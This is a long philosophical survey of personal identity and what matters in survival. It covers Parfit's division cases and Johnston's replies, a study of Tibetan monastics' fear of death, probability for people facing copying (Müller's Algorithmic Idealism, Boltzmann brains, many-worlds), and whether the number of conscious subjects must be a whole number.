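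Parfit also compares a patient who sees division as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double his remaining years would kill him. In division, the two sets of years are lived at the same time. Parfit writes personal identity as a sum, PI = R + U, where R is Relation R and U is the fact that R holds with only one future person. Whether U holds does not change how the patient is related to Lefty, so Parfit thinks it makes only a little difference to the relation's value.

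Division might still be somewhat worse or better than ordinary survival, but not in ways that make it anything like death. If Parfit's main ambition were to write a certain book, both Lefty and Righty would want to write it, and there would be no point in both doing so. The woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But if he wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each could have one of these careers and be proud of the other person.

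The argument's second step shows that the patient has the same relation to Lefty in both cases. To get to the third, we must also assume that what matters depends only on that relation, and not on what happens to anyone else. Williams had made a similar demand about identity itself. He thought that whether a future person is me cannot depend on what happens to other people or on a trivial fact. Parfit argues that no plausible account of identity can meet both requirements. If survival requires there to be only one candidate, then whether Parfit wakes up with one half of his brain depends on what happens to the other half somewhere else, as in the case of the two hospitals. We could avoid this by requiring a survivor to have more than half of the original brain, since two people can't both have that much. But then whether someone survives could depend on a few cells.

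Parfit thinks we should stop imposing these requirements on identity and apply them to what matters. A critic might ask why uniqueness cannot matter too, since winning a race means less if everybody crosses the line together. But people mostly want to survive so that they can see their children grow up, finish their work and enjoy their lives. Lefty can do most of this whatever Righty does. The assumption therefore seems reasonable, although the case of the two authors shows that it is not exactly right.

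### Whether one strange case can unseat ordinary concern

The philosopher Mark Johnston agrees with Parfit about how to feel about division but draws a different conclusion. Garrett explains that Johnston presents the case as a conflict between five plausible assumptions:

- Persons are entirely material.
- Whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another does not depend on anyone else.
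- A person cannot be in two separate places at once, as a colour can.
- Two persons cannot be in exactly the same place at once.
- One person cannot have two independently functioning bodies.

Believers in souls reject the first assumption, and Parfit rejects the second. Johnston sees no reason to reject any particular one. He thinks our beliefs about persons work well in everyday life but don't yield a consistent answer here, so it is indeterminate whether the patient is Lefty and whether he is Righty.

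Johnston admits that if he were about to divide, he would not make a significant sacrifice to ensure that only one transplant worked, even though he would definitely survive only in that case. But he denies that this shows identity never matters. In our ordinary concern for ourselves, we presuppose that there will be a definite fact about who we are, and that only one future person will continue our mental lives. When these presuppositions fail, our usual concern neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and we have to decide how to extend it. Caring about both Lefty and Righty is, in words that Garrett quotes, "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case".

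Garrett thinks Johnston has not shown that special concern requires having only one successor. Having only one may just have always accompanied such concern, because people don't actually divide. He also finds it odd to call the case indeterminate, because identity is usually indeterminate when something is missing, and in division everything is present twice. Johnston's answer also doesn't preserve the assumption that identity is independent of other people, because Johnston accepts that the patient would definitely have been Lefty if Righty had never existed.

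In Garrett's lopsided version of the case, one half of the brain supports nearly all of the patient's memories and character, while the person with the other half has a mental age of four. Most people would say that the patient is the first person. But if surgeons had destroyed the first half, they would probably say that he had survived, badly impaired, as the second. Here it seems clear which person is the patient, yet the answer still depends on whether the other person exists.

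These objections damage Johnston's account of who survives more than his point about concern. Something can matter in normal circumstances and have an acceptable substitute in strange ones. The Double Case shows that this concern can be reasonable without definite identity, but not that identity gives us no reason for concern when it is present. Parfit can ask why it is reasonable to extend concern to Lefty and Righty but not to two strangers, and the natural answer is that Relation R connects the patient to both Lefty and Righty. Johnston can still say that Relation R justifies this concern only because it normally amounts to identity. To settle whether identity or Relation R matters in itself, Parfit needs an argument that does not rely on division.

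Johnston also thinks the case suggests that persons are not substances, because either of two parts could secure a person's survival. Garrett compares this to our having two kidneys, either of which can take over from the other. No one concludes that a human body therefore isn't a substance. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests that division by itself counts against an indivisible self but not against ordinary physical things.

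### Arguing from below and from above

Parfit's other argument, which he calls the Argument from Below, starts from his view that identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity. He claims that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. If so, identity cannot matter in itself.

Johnston replies with an Argument from Above, which holds that even if the lower-level facts do not matter in themselves, they may matter because they make up a higher-level fact that does. Parfit illustrates the disagreement with a patient whose heart is still beating but who will never regain consciousness. If we argue from below, we ask whether it is good in itself that the patient's heart and other organs still work. If it is not, it does not matter that the patient is still alive. If we argue from above, we say that it is good to be alive, and therefore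 good that the heart keeps beating. Many people will agree with Parfit about this patient, although those who believe that every human life has value will not.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to two ways of treating a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace the brain in a hundred operations, each time removing one part and inserting a healthy copy. Or they could remove all the old parts first and then insert all the copies. On the view that survival requires the same brain, the patient survives the first treatment, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the second. Yet the new brain consists of the same cells either way, and only the order of the removals and insertions differs. Parfit thinks no one would care about this order if it did not affect whether we call the resulting person the patient.

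Johnston objects that the Argument from Below would show that nothing matters. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. The movement of a particle does not matter in itself, so the argument seems to imply that pain and happiness don't matter either.

Parfit answers by limiting his principle to facts that are merely conceptual in relation to other facts. The fact that some trees form a copse is of this kind, but facts about a person are not related to facts about particles in this way. Someone could know how every particle in a woman's body moved, and understand every word in the language, and still not be able to work out whether she was in pain. Parfit also imagines knowing that he will feel seasick when he crosses the English Channel. He might wonder whether seasickness counts as pain, but the answer would not make the crossing any better or worse.

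According to *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism*, a recent paper, Johnston responded in 2010 that the connection between identity and continuity is not conceptual. Nobody can discover that there are no souls just by thinking about the word "person". Parfit rejects souls partly for lack of evidence, and says that evidence of reincarnation could have supported them. The paper concludes that Parfit's defence fails.

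I think Parfit has an answer, because he claims only that someone with no false beliefs about what persons are could work out the facts about identity from the other facts. We need evidence to learn that there are no souls, just as we might need evidence to learn that no spirit lives in a group of trees. Once we have it, whether to call a future person "me" could still be a matter of how we use the word. But people who believe in souls, or are still undecided, have no reason to accept this part of the argument.

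Johnston also points out that a painting can have value even though the paint and canvas matter only because they make up the painting. But the lower-level facts include how the paint is arranged, and the arrangement is much of what we value. Parfit can similarly say that what matters about a person's life is how its experiences are related.

*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* proposes a more radical defence, based on Siderits's account of Buddhist philosophy. On this account, nothing made of parts ultimately exists, so no fact ultimately consists in other facts, and Johnston's objection about particles does not apply. Persons are useful fictions. People who think of a future person as themselves look after their health and save for retirement, which reduces suffering. But the fiction has no value of its own. Pain does ultimately exist, and it is bad wherever it occurs.

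This defence requires two claims that are hard to accept, that tables and persons do not ultimately exist and that our basic reason is to reduce suffering, no matter whose it is. The argument from division needed neither. Parfit's patient had a special reason to care about Lefty and Righty, but if the Buddhist defence is right, he has at most a practical reason to think of them as himself.

The dispute has also affected a newer debate about "personites", which are like persons but last for a shorter time. Johnston argues that personites do not exist, because they would have the same moral status as persons, which he thinks we cannot accept. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, draws on Johnston's earlier debate with Parfit to reply that a plausible ethical theory could accept that personites have this status.

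### As good as survival, or as bad as a Replica

In the 1987 essay, Parfit writes that ordinary survival is "about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica." He has in mind a traveller who refuses to use the Teletransporter because he believes the person on Mars will not be him. The traveller knows that this person will have his memories and character, and he objects to more than the unusual way the machine transmits them. He fears that a further fact will be missing, the one that would make this person really him. If Parfit is right, that fact is also missing when the traveller goes to bed and wakes up in the morning.

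This comparison requires more than the argument from division. Lefty and Righty each have half of the patient's brain, whereas a Replica has none of it. Someone could therefore welcome division but still refuse to enter the Teletransporter, because they think Relation R matters only when its cause is a surviving brain. Parfit tries to weaken this position with his case of the two brain treatments, by showing how little difference there may be between keeping a brain and replacing it.

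If ordinary survival and having a Replica are about equally good, we can conclude that having a Replica is fine, because Relation R is what matters and the traveller keeps all of it. Or we can conclude that ordinary survival is much less good than we thought, because no one has the kind of reason for concern that a further fact would have given. Both conclusions are consistent with the comparison, and Parfit leaves the choice open when he says that division is about as good, or as bad, as ordinary survival.

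People who draw the more cheerful conclusion can go on planning and worrying much as before, but they must be willing to worry about people who are not strictly themselves. Otsuka holds that it can be rational to anticipate someone else's experiences, such as those of a person who results from one's own division. Parfit admits that it is hard to feel this way about a Replica. He would find it much easier to believe that what matters is whether he himself will still be alive.

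In his later essay, Parfit is more doubtful about concern for one's own future, which he divides into several attitudes. People want to achieve their ambitions, and they care about their own well-being somewhat as they care about their friends'. Neither attitude seems to depend on a further fact. But people also look forward to their own pleasures and dread their own pains. Parfit might care more about his child's future pain than about his own, but he could not fearfully anticipate the child's pain. He suggests that this kind of concern may weaken, and may turn out to have no ground, once people stop believing that their continued existence is deep and simple.

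On this view, Parfit says, his own death is only the fact that after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will be directly caused by his brain or connected in certain ways to his present experiences. He says that when he describes it this way, his death "seems to disappear".

The consolation depends on what we conclude about survival. If Relation R matters as much as identity seemed to, death is still a great loss, because no future person will have Relation R to the dying person. The new description makes death less frightening only if Relation R matters less than we thought. But then a person also has less reason to be glad that she will wake up tomorrow. Parfit can consistently hold an intermediate view, that Relation R matters but less than a further fact would have. The new description would then offer only partial consolation.

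### Fear of death among Buddhist monastics

Buddhist philosophers also argue that fear of death rests on an illusion of a lasting self. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who reject such a self fear death less. They questioned Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan monastic scholars how a good Buddhist should answer some of the questions.

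Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life. They also said whether they reassured themselves about death with the thought that no self stays the same anyway. Nichols and colleagues measured fear with 31 statements about dying in a year's time. Four of these were about the annihilation of the self, including one about being frightened "because of the loss and destruction of the self".

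In another task, participants imagined that they had six months to live. They could take the only dose of a medicine and live six months longer, or let it go to a stranger, who might gain anything from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many would keep the medicine in every case.

| Group | Number asked about fear | Belief in a core self (1 to 7) | Reassured by the absence of a self | Fear of self-annihilation (1 to 7) | Would always keep the medicine |
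|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 300 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 200 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 99 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 300 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 359 | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 297 | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 30 | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | Not asked |

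The monastics were much more afraid of self-annihilation than any other group and much less willing to give up the medicine, although Nichols and colleagues had expected them to be the least afraid and the most generous. They believed in an afterlife no less than the other religious groups did, so a lack of hope for another life does not explain the result. On the whole fear scale, however, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups. The abstract's claim that they feared death more than anyone else is true only of the four statements about the self.

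The results count against the simple prediction that people who deny a lasting self will be less afraid of losing it, but they do not show that the denial makes people more afraid. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to reject a core self, yet they feared self-annihilation about as much as the Hindus and Americans, who mostly believed in one. Monastics differ from laypeople in many ways besides their beliefs, and the study compared existing groups without changing what anyone believed. The medicine task is also hard to interpret. Nichols and colleagues note that monastics might keep the medicine because they expect to do more good with their lives than a random stranger would.

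The monastics also denied more than Parfit does. All 60 who were asked to compare their present personality, values and other important characteristics with those they would have in five years gave 0 on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). Parfit thinks many such connections hold over five years of an ordinary life. The monastics may have been giving the answer their training had taught them, which may differ from how they think about themselves when they make plans or remember the past.

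Nichols and colleagues think that when people remember an event, it seems to them that they were there, whatever they believe about the self. In a famous Tibetan autobiography, Milarepa recalls returning home and finding his mother's bones, and describes his grief as his own, not as that of an earlier collection of thoughts and feelings. Perhaps the monastics kept this sense of continuing through one life while their training weakened their belief in a self that continues into the next, so death would threaten the only self they still felt they had.

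This would explain the fear, but the study did not test it directly. The explanation fits a traditional Buddhist distinction between belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, and instinctive belief, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so people who have meditated for decades might answer differently.

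## What someone about to be copied should expect

On the Bundle Theory, someone who knows exactly what a copying machine will do knows everything about what will happen. But a person about to enter the machine still has to expect something. The physicist Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a computer simulation. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a convinced physicalist, laughs and calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later. Müller thinks the patient deserves an answer.

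The question gets harder when there will be two copies. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) describe a machine that copies a woman, Freya, in her sleep. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before the experiment, Freya wonders which colour she will see. Scientists could repeat the experiment thousands of times and would always find one woman in each room, so their results would fit whatever chance Freya gave herself of seeing green, whether 1% or 99%.

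An Ego Theorist can say that Freya doesn't know where her ego will wake up, but a Bundle Theorist thinks there is no such fact to know. A Bundle Theorist could adopt the philosopher Theodore Sider's view that a person is strictly a momentary stage, and that "I will" means that a suitably connected later stage will. Freya can then truly say that she will wake up in a blue room and that she will wake up in a green room, but not that she will wake up in both at once. This avoids contradiction but doesn't tell her how strongly to expect either colour.

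### Counting the copies

The obvious suggestion is to treat the copies alike, which gives each room a chance of one half. The philosopher Adam Elga defends a rule of this kind for people who know they have exact duplicates. In his example, the villain Dr Evil, safe on his Moon base, learns that his enemies on Earth have made a duplicate of him who is having exactly the same experiences. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga thinks Dr Evil should consider it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and so should surrender.

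Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that reason does not require a copy to assign any particular probability to being one copy or another. People who wake up and wonder what time it is can base an estimate on what they know about the biological processes that determined when they woke. But suppose one copy of a woman has blue hair, the other has green hair, and neither has looked in a mirror. No process has assigned the woman to one copy or the other. Adlam concludes that any consistent probabilities are acceptable, and that a copy's bets only express what she wants. For example, someone who wants as many copies as possible to win money will bet as if she were equally likely to be any of them.

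Counting copies can also make people with the same information disagree. Suppose Freya and her friend Wigner fall asleep, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine turns Freya into 99 copies but leaves Wigner alone. Wigner should give tails a chance of one half. But Freya would wake up 99 times after heads and once after tails, so if she counts awakenings, she should give tails a chance of 1%. Jones and Müller prove that Elga's rule conflicts with two other plausible principles. One is that if several copies are about to go through the same procedure, learning which copy you are should not change your predictions. The other is that if someone with the same theory and knowledge as you is nearly sure of something, you can be nearly sure of it too. The rule also can't be applied to infinitely many copies, because a probability can't be divided equally among them.

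### Chances without a world

Müller's theory, Algorithmic Idealism, replaces counting with a law about what happens next. In July 2026 he debated it with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) uses Parfit's contrast between the Ego and Bundle Theories to test Algorithmic Idealism.

The first of the theory's two postulates is that a pattern of information, which Müller calls a self state, completely describes a first person at a given moment. We can think of it as a long string of 0s and 1s. It includes unconscious memories as well as experiences, and even someone under anaesthetic has one. Müller denies that the pattern has to be that of a particular brain in a particular place, though many philosophers who agree that a mind is a pattern would say it does. If two brains have the same pattern,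 he thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them you are, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the number five is really the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

Under the second postulate, if you are in pattern x now, you will be in some other pattern y next, and each possible y has an objective chance, written P(y|x). This chance is the probability that an ideal method of prediction would assign to y given a full description of x. The laws of physics can't supply it, because the patterns are not in any physical world. In the version that Müller has worked out mathematically, the pattern is a string, and each step adds a 0 or a 1. A future is more likely if a computer program needs little extra information to produce it from the present pattern. For instance, after a long series of 1s, another 1 is much more likely than a 0.

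A person's pattern contains many regularities from a lifetime on a planet with stable laws, so the theory predicts that those regularities will continue. Müller has proved that, if physical processes are computable, the theory's predictions come to match those of physics as the string grows longer. People will therefore nearly always have experiences as if they lived in a physical world. Unlike physics, the theory also assigns probabilities to what someone about to be copied will experience next.

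### McQueen's dilemma

McQueen asks what these chances are chances of. If a self moves from one pattern to the next, there must be selves in addition to patterns, as on the Ego Theory, and a pattern has no self until one moves into it. When surgeons divide a patient's brain, the two possible futures are about equally compressible (each needs about the same amount of extra information), so each has a chance of about 0.5. The patient's self moves into one of them. The other body apparently has no self, although it talks like anyone else and nobody can tell which body it is. Something similar could happen during an ordinary conversation if your sister's self moved into some very unlikely pattern. You would still see her sitting opposite you, but it is unclear who would be there.

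Müller's law only describes which pattern follows which, so it could not give the second body a new self. McQueen adds that if selves exist as well as patterns, there must be a definite number of them, whereas Müller holds that there is no well-defined number of agents.

Alternatively, selves emerge from patterns, as the Bundle Theory holds. McQueen argues that this requires a physical world, because continuity in space and time ties a series of mental states into one life. Müller's patterns, however, are abstract, like numbers, and all of them exist. There are patterns for reading the next sentence, rereading this one, and throwing the page away, and each has some chance of coming next. Saying that a self follows the most likely path would mean that nothing unlikely could ever happen to anyone, and a patient whose brain is divided has no most likely path.

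I find this second half of the dilemma less convincing. In Müller's mathematical version, strings only grow, so each one contains all its earlier stages and has exactly one past. A Bundle Theorist could treat a string and its earlier stages as a single life, and say that lives are constantly dividing. Having several successors did not trouble Parfit, who thought a patient could have what matters with both Lefty and Righty. But nobody in Müller's version can ever forget anything, which he regards as a defect, and he hopes to replace this version. It would also remain unclear what it means for one branch of a life to be more likely than another if both exist.

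### Alice and her successors

Müller replies that the theory requires no selves, only momentary states. He imagines a machine that copies a woman called Alice. The two copies observe different things, then the machine copies each of them, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ people (1,024 after ten rounds), all of whom remember being Alice and say they are conscious. Müller thinks we should believe them all. Under the theory, the original Alice has a chance P(y|x) of ending up in each final pattern, but no outside observer could discover which one she ended up in.

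Suppose that in every round one copy sees blue and the other sees green, with an equal chance of each. After ten rounds, 912 of the 1,024 people will have seen blue between three and seven times, and one will have seen only blue. She may well conclude that the chances were not equal. Müller compares her to a lottery winner who refuses to believe that winning is unlikely, and says that you are very unlikely to end up as her.

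Algorithmic Idealism doesn't guarantee equal chances. Müller's rule is that compressible futures are more likely, and "blue every time" is a simpler record than an irregular list of blues and greens. Over many rounds, the rule should therefore give it a higher chance than any particular irregular list, whereas someone who counted copies would give every record the same chance. So what Alice should expect can depend on which method she uses, and she couldn't find out which to follow from any experiment that other people could check.

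The comparison with the lottery also obscures an important difference. Only one lottery ticket wins, and a ticket's chance is its chance of being that one, whereas all of Alice's successors will exist, whatever their chances. Saying that she is unlikely to end up as the woman who saw only blue suggests that she will end up as only one of the 1,024, as an Ego Theorist would say.

### Brains formed by chance

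Müller's main application is to a problem in cosmology, where chance makes the copies. In a universe that lasts long enough, random movements of matter will occasionally assemble what cosmologists call a Boltzmann brain, a working brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Such accidents are extremely rare, but Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, explains how these brains could outnumber us. Ordinary observers need something like a star, and stars will exist for only a limited time, but chance could keep producing brains for much longer. Nearly all the brains in exactly your present state would then be Boltzmann brains. Those that survived for a few more moments would see their familiar surroundings give way to random radiation.

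Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) points out that we can't rule out being Boltzmann brains by checking that our surroundings are still there, because chance will also produce observers who seem to remember having just checked. But if you accept that you are a Boltzmann brain, your knowledge of physics would be an accident too, and it was your only reason for believing in such brains. Carroll calls theories that lead to this result cognitively unstable, and thinks cosmologists should reject any theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

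According to this reasoning, if most brains like yours are Boltzmann brains, you are probably one too. Jones and Müller object that physics gives only the numbers of brains, and that inferring this from those numbers requires an extra rule such as Elga's. On Algorithmic Idealism, you are the pattern these brains share, not any one of them, and what happens to you next depends only on that pattern. An ordinary next minute on Earth takes little extra information to describe, while random radiation cannot be compressed. The ordinary minute is therefore far more likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are, so cosmologists cannot reject a theory by counting them.

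McQueen thinks a definite number of selves would undermine this solution. That does not seem to follow, because his imagined selves would occupy patterns, not brains, so more Boltzmann brains would not mean more selves. His better objection uses one of Müller's own examples, an insect walking towards the edge of a table. The insect's nervous system may contain signs of the edge that the insect is not aware of, which make its fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain might similarly contain signs of the chaos around it, and its disintegration would then be likely. Müller answers that the chaos around a typical Boltzmann brain has almost nothing to do with the brain's state, so the brain would contain no such signs. But he concedes that the theory still needs an account of what people should expect when they know only part of their own pattern.

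### Expecting more than one world

Physicists discuss a similar question about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett published in 1957. On this interpretation, when someone measures a particle that could register "up" or "down", both results occur, and the observer branches along with everything else. Each branch has a weight, equal to the probability that standard quantum mechanics gives the result in that branch. But if the observer knows that both results will occur, it is unclear what she could be uncertain about.

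*Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* considers whether she should expect both futures, one or the other, or oblivion. Oblivion has few supporters, according to *What is Probability?*, because each successor functions exactly as the original did. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, gives three accounts of her uncertainty:

- A person is a whole history, so the observer cannot know in advance which of many histories is hers. This is close to David Lewis's view that two people share the body before a division.
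- The uncertainty comes just after the measurement, while the observer's eyes are still closed. There are now two observers, and neither knows which result is in front of her. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports the philosopher David Albert's objection that this uncertainty comes too late.
- The observer knows everything but still cannot prepare fully for both results, so she has to divide her resources between them, as an uncertain person would.

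The last account suits a Bundle Theorist best, since it requires no hidden fact about which successor the observer will be. She can then use the weights to decide how much to provide for each successor. Everett's followers also have a reason to reject simple counting, because *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) notes that treating two successors equally would give each result a chance of one half whatever the weights were, which would contradict quantum mechanics. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that nearly all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are really about where we are in a branching reality. If so, Freya's situation is much less unusual than it looks. But physicists can compare branch weights with the results of repeated measurements, and nobody can do this for Freya's two rooms.

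### What "you" refers to

Müller treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question and does not define "me". He points out that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. This is a reasonable defence of using a theory before fully understanding it, but physicists trust quantum theory because of experiments that anyone can repeat. Müller acknowledges this difference and agrees with McQueen that he needs to explain the chances more clearly.

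His reply avoids the Ego Theory's strangest consequence, because all of Alice's successors are conscious and none of them is waiting for a self to arrive. But some of his descriptions seem to require a traveller. His 2024 paper sketches a possible version of the theory in which "you are on an infinite journey" that visits every pattern infinitely many times. In this version, whenever something erases most of your memory, you fall out of one world and eventually find yourself in another. No body, memory or character connects the stages of this journey, so it is hard to see what would make them all yours. The traveller closely resembles the featureless egos that Parfit discussed.

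Müller could drop the idea that Alice travels to one of her successors and keep only the mathematics, which assigns a number to each of them. A Bundle Theorist could use these numbers to decide how much Alice should care about each successor. Alice might then ask why she should care more about the successors whose experiences are easier to compress, when she may be just as strongly connected to the others. If each number is instead the chance that Alice will become that successor and none of the others, there is a further fact about who she becomes, and the theory does not explain what that fact consists in.

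## How many persons there are

After ten rounds in Müller's copying machine, 1,024 people remember being Alice. Ego Theorists and Bundle Theorists can agree on that number, because each person has her own body and stream of consciousness and, from then on, her own life. Counting people is harder when two of them share a body, a brain or a past.

On the Ego Theory, there are as many persons as there are Egos. Most Ego Theorists think that an Ego is either wholly present or absent, so the number of persons is always a whole number, but it may be impossible to find out what that number is. What looks like a single life might even involve many Egos, one after another.

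A Bundle Theorist could count streams of consciousness or lives, by which Parfit means psychologically continuous series of events. People usually count living bodies. The three methods nearly always give the same number, but not in every case in the table below.

Two of the cases are real. Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins who have separate heads and brains but share a torso. The Hogan twins have overlapping brains, and each can report some of the other's sensations.

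| Case | Egos | Streams | Lives | Living bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | One, or an undetectable succession | One | One | One |
| A patient the day before division | One | One | One so far, or two that overlap | One |
| Lefty and Righty after division | Two, at most one of them the patient's | Two | Two, with a shared past | Two |
| A traveller on Earth and his Replica on Mars | Two | Two | Two, with a shared past | Two |
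| The Hensel twins | Two | Two | Two | One, on the most natural view |
| The Hogan twins | Presumably two | Perhaps no definite number | Two | Two, joined at the head |

Every method gives a count of two persons for the traveller and his Replica. People disagree about which of them, if either, is the person who entered the cubicle, and counting cannot settle the question. The methods give different or doubtful answers for the patient before division and for both pairs of twins.

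### One patient or two

David Lewis held that there are already two persons before the operation, even though the patient seems to be one. He thought of a person as made up of brief temporal parts, or person-stages, as a road is made up of shorter stretches. On his definition, a person is a collection of stages that are all R-related to one another, and the collection includes every stage that is R-related to all the others in it.

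The stages before the operation are R-related to both Lefty's later stages and Righty's, but Lefty's later stages are not R-related to Righty's. So there are two such collections, which share every stage up to the operation. Lewis suggested that before a division we should still count people who have shared all their stages so far as one, so a nurse should report one patient in the bed. Likewise, someone who crosses a stretch of tarmac that belongs to two roads has crossed only one road.

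Lewis wanted to show that nobody has to choose between identity and Relation R. As Theodore Sider's *All the World's a Stage* explains, both can be what matters in survival if two stages belong to a single person exactly when they are R-related.

Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), objected that this does not reconcile the two. In his example, Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for many years. The patient's stage before the operation is R-related to Righty's old age, so if Relation R is what matters, Lefty has what matters in survival. But Righty's old age is not part of Lefty's life. Both stages belong to a single person, Righty, but Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?"

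Parfit also found it strange to count the patient as two people. The patient is like any other single person, and Lewis counts two only because of what will happen to him later. Parfit compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that Lefty cannot want exactly what Parfit supposes he wants. Before the operation, one shared stage does the thinking for both people. It cannot have one wish on Lefty's behalf and a different one on Righty's, so neither can have the ordinary wish "let me survive". The closest wish they can have is "let us survive", which might be the strong wish that both survive or the weak wish that at least one does. The weak wish is satisfied even though Lefty dies early.

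Lewis thinks that most of us have the weak wish without noticing. He borrows a test from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which people have their minds recorded from time to time. If someone dies in an accident, technicians play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. In effect, the person divided when the recording was made, and one branch ended in the accident. A customer who would be content with this insurance, apart from any worries about the new body, wants at least one branch to continue but does not need both to.

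Lewis's position is consistent, but it preserves little of the common-sense belief that identity matters. People who hope to wake up after surgery don't think they are hoping that at least one of the persons now sharing their thoughts will wake up. Lewis also says that this weak wish is equivalent to wanting one's present stage to be R-related to later ones, which is what Parfit said we should want.

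Other philosophers avoid counting two patients by making the count depend on the time. Baber (2024) holds that there is one person before a division and two afterwards, each of whom was that person. On this view, the question of how many there were all along has no answer. This suits a Bundle Theorist, who can describe everything that happens without needing a single total.

### Numbers that are not whole

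On Baber's view, there is still a definite whole number of people at any one time. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that sometimes there is no such number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, including every experience unified with all the others. If Marcel's taste of a cake dipped in tea is unified with a memory of his childhood, the taste and the memory belong to one subject. An experience unified with neither belongs to another subject.

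They chose this definition of a subject because it makes their conclusion especially hard to accept. Bodies can overlap, and Parfit's cases show how lives might gradually merge, but a field of experience seems to be either one thing or two. They do not claim that a person is a subject in this sense.

Their argument starts from something that has no brain, such as a fertilised egg, and follows it through tiny changes until it is a newborn child. There are four possibilities:

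1. It was a conscious subject from the beginning.
2. It never becomes one.
3. It becomes one at an exact moment.
4. There is a period in which the number of subjects is neither definitely zero nor definitely one.

Some panpsychists think that every collection of particles is conscious, and some people deny that anything is. Everyone else has to choose between saying that consciousness begins at an exact moment and saying that it begins over an unclear period. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it hard to believe that it begins in a particular nanosecond. Close inspection shows intermediate states even in changes that seem sudden, such as a beam snapping or water freezing. Anyone who thinks the count is always a whole number must also say that no possible series of changes, in any kind of creature, includes an unclear stage.

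The same reasoning applies between one subject and two. The philosopher Luke Roelofs imagines joining two brains, one neural connection at a time, until they support a single subject. If the number of subjects must always be whole, then one connection among billions turns two subjects into one. The difficulty would be greater for an artificial system that Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine, with a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on the planet below, each with its own processor. The system is plausibly one subject if its parts exchange enough information, and plausibly 201 if they exchange very little. For some amount of exchange in between, "101" would be a misleading answer, because nothing in the system would resemble 101 separate people.

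The number of subjects can fail to be a definite whole number in two ways. It might be indeterminate, so that neither "one" nor "two" is definitely correct, or it might be definite but fall between whole numbers, like 0.36 of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that one or the other must sometimes happen. They compare subjects to clouds, which we can often count but which sometimes cluster in ways that a map describes better than any number.

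Many people will object that half a subject is inconceivable. They will say that Marcel can lose the taste and then most of the memory until only a faint glow is left, but as long as he experiences anything, there is definitely one subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the objector wants to imagine a definite feeling of being something that doesn't definitely feel any way at all. Nobody could do this, so our failure to do it is not evidence that half a subject is impossible. Creatures that often passed through such a state might have a word for it, and might even recall it by briefly entering a similar state, while we would be like someone trying to imagine a bat's echolocation.

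This answers the objection but does not show that such creatures are possible. The argument from gradual change has to show that, and it is most effective against people who think consciousness depends wholly on how a brain is organised. Swinburne could give the same reply as in the Combined Spectrum, that a tiny change might cause a soul to leave. Integrated Information Theory also always yields a whole number of subjects, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson count this against the theory, because it implies that a minute change in structure can greatly change that number.

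Someone who believes that the number of persons must be a whole number might try counting overlapping fields of experience. Suppose two aliens share a little brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. We would naturally count two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and only two are unshared, a green dot on the far left and a red dot on the far right. This is partial unity, because all the experiences occur together except the two dots, which don't occur with each other.

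Strictly, there are still two fields, just as the numbers from 1 to 999,999 and from 2 to 1,000,000 are two different sets. But the aliens now function almost exactly like one individual, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it would be wrongheaded to call them two subjects. If they are right, the rule that guarantees a whole number of subjects produces counts that are useless for most purposes.

### Too many overlapping subjects

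Cutter uses overlap to argue against physicalism. He takes it as common sense that exactly one conscious being is sitting in your chair, and argues that a physicalist cannot explain why there is only one.

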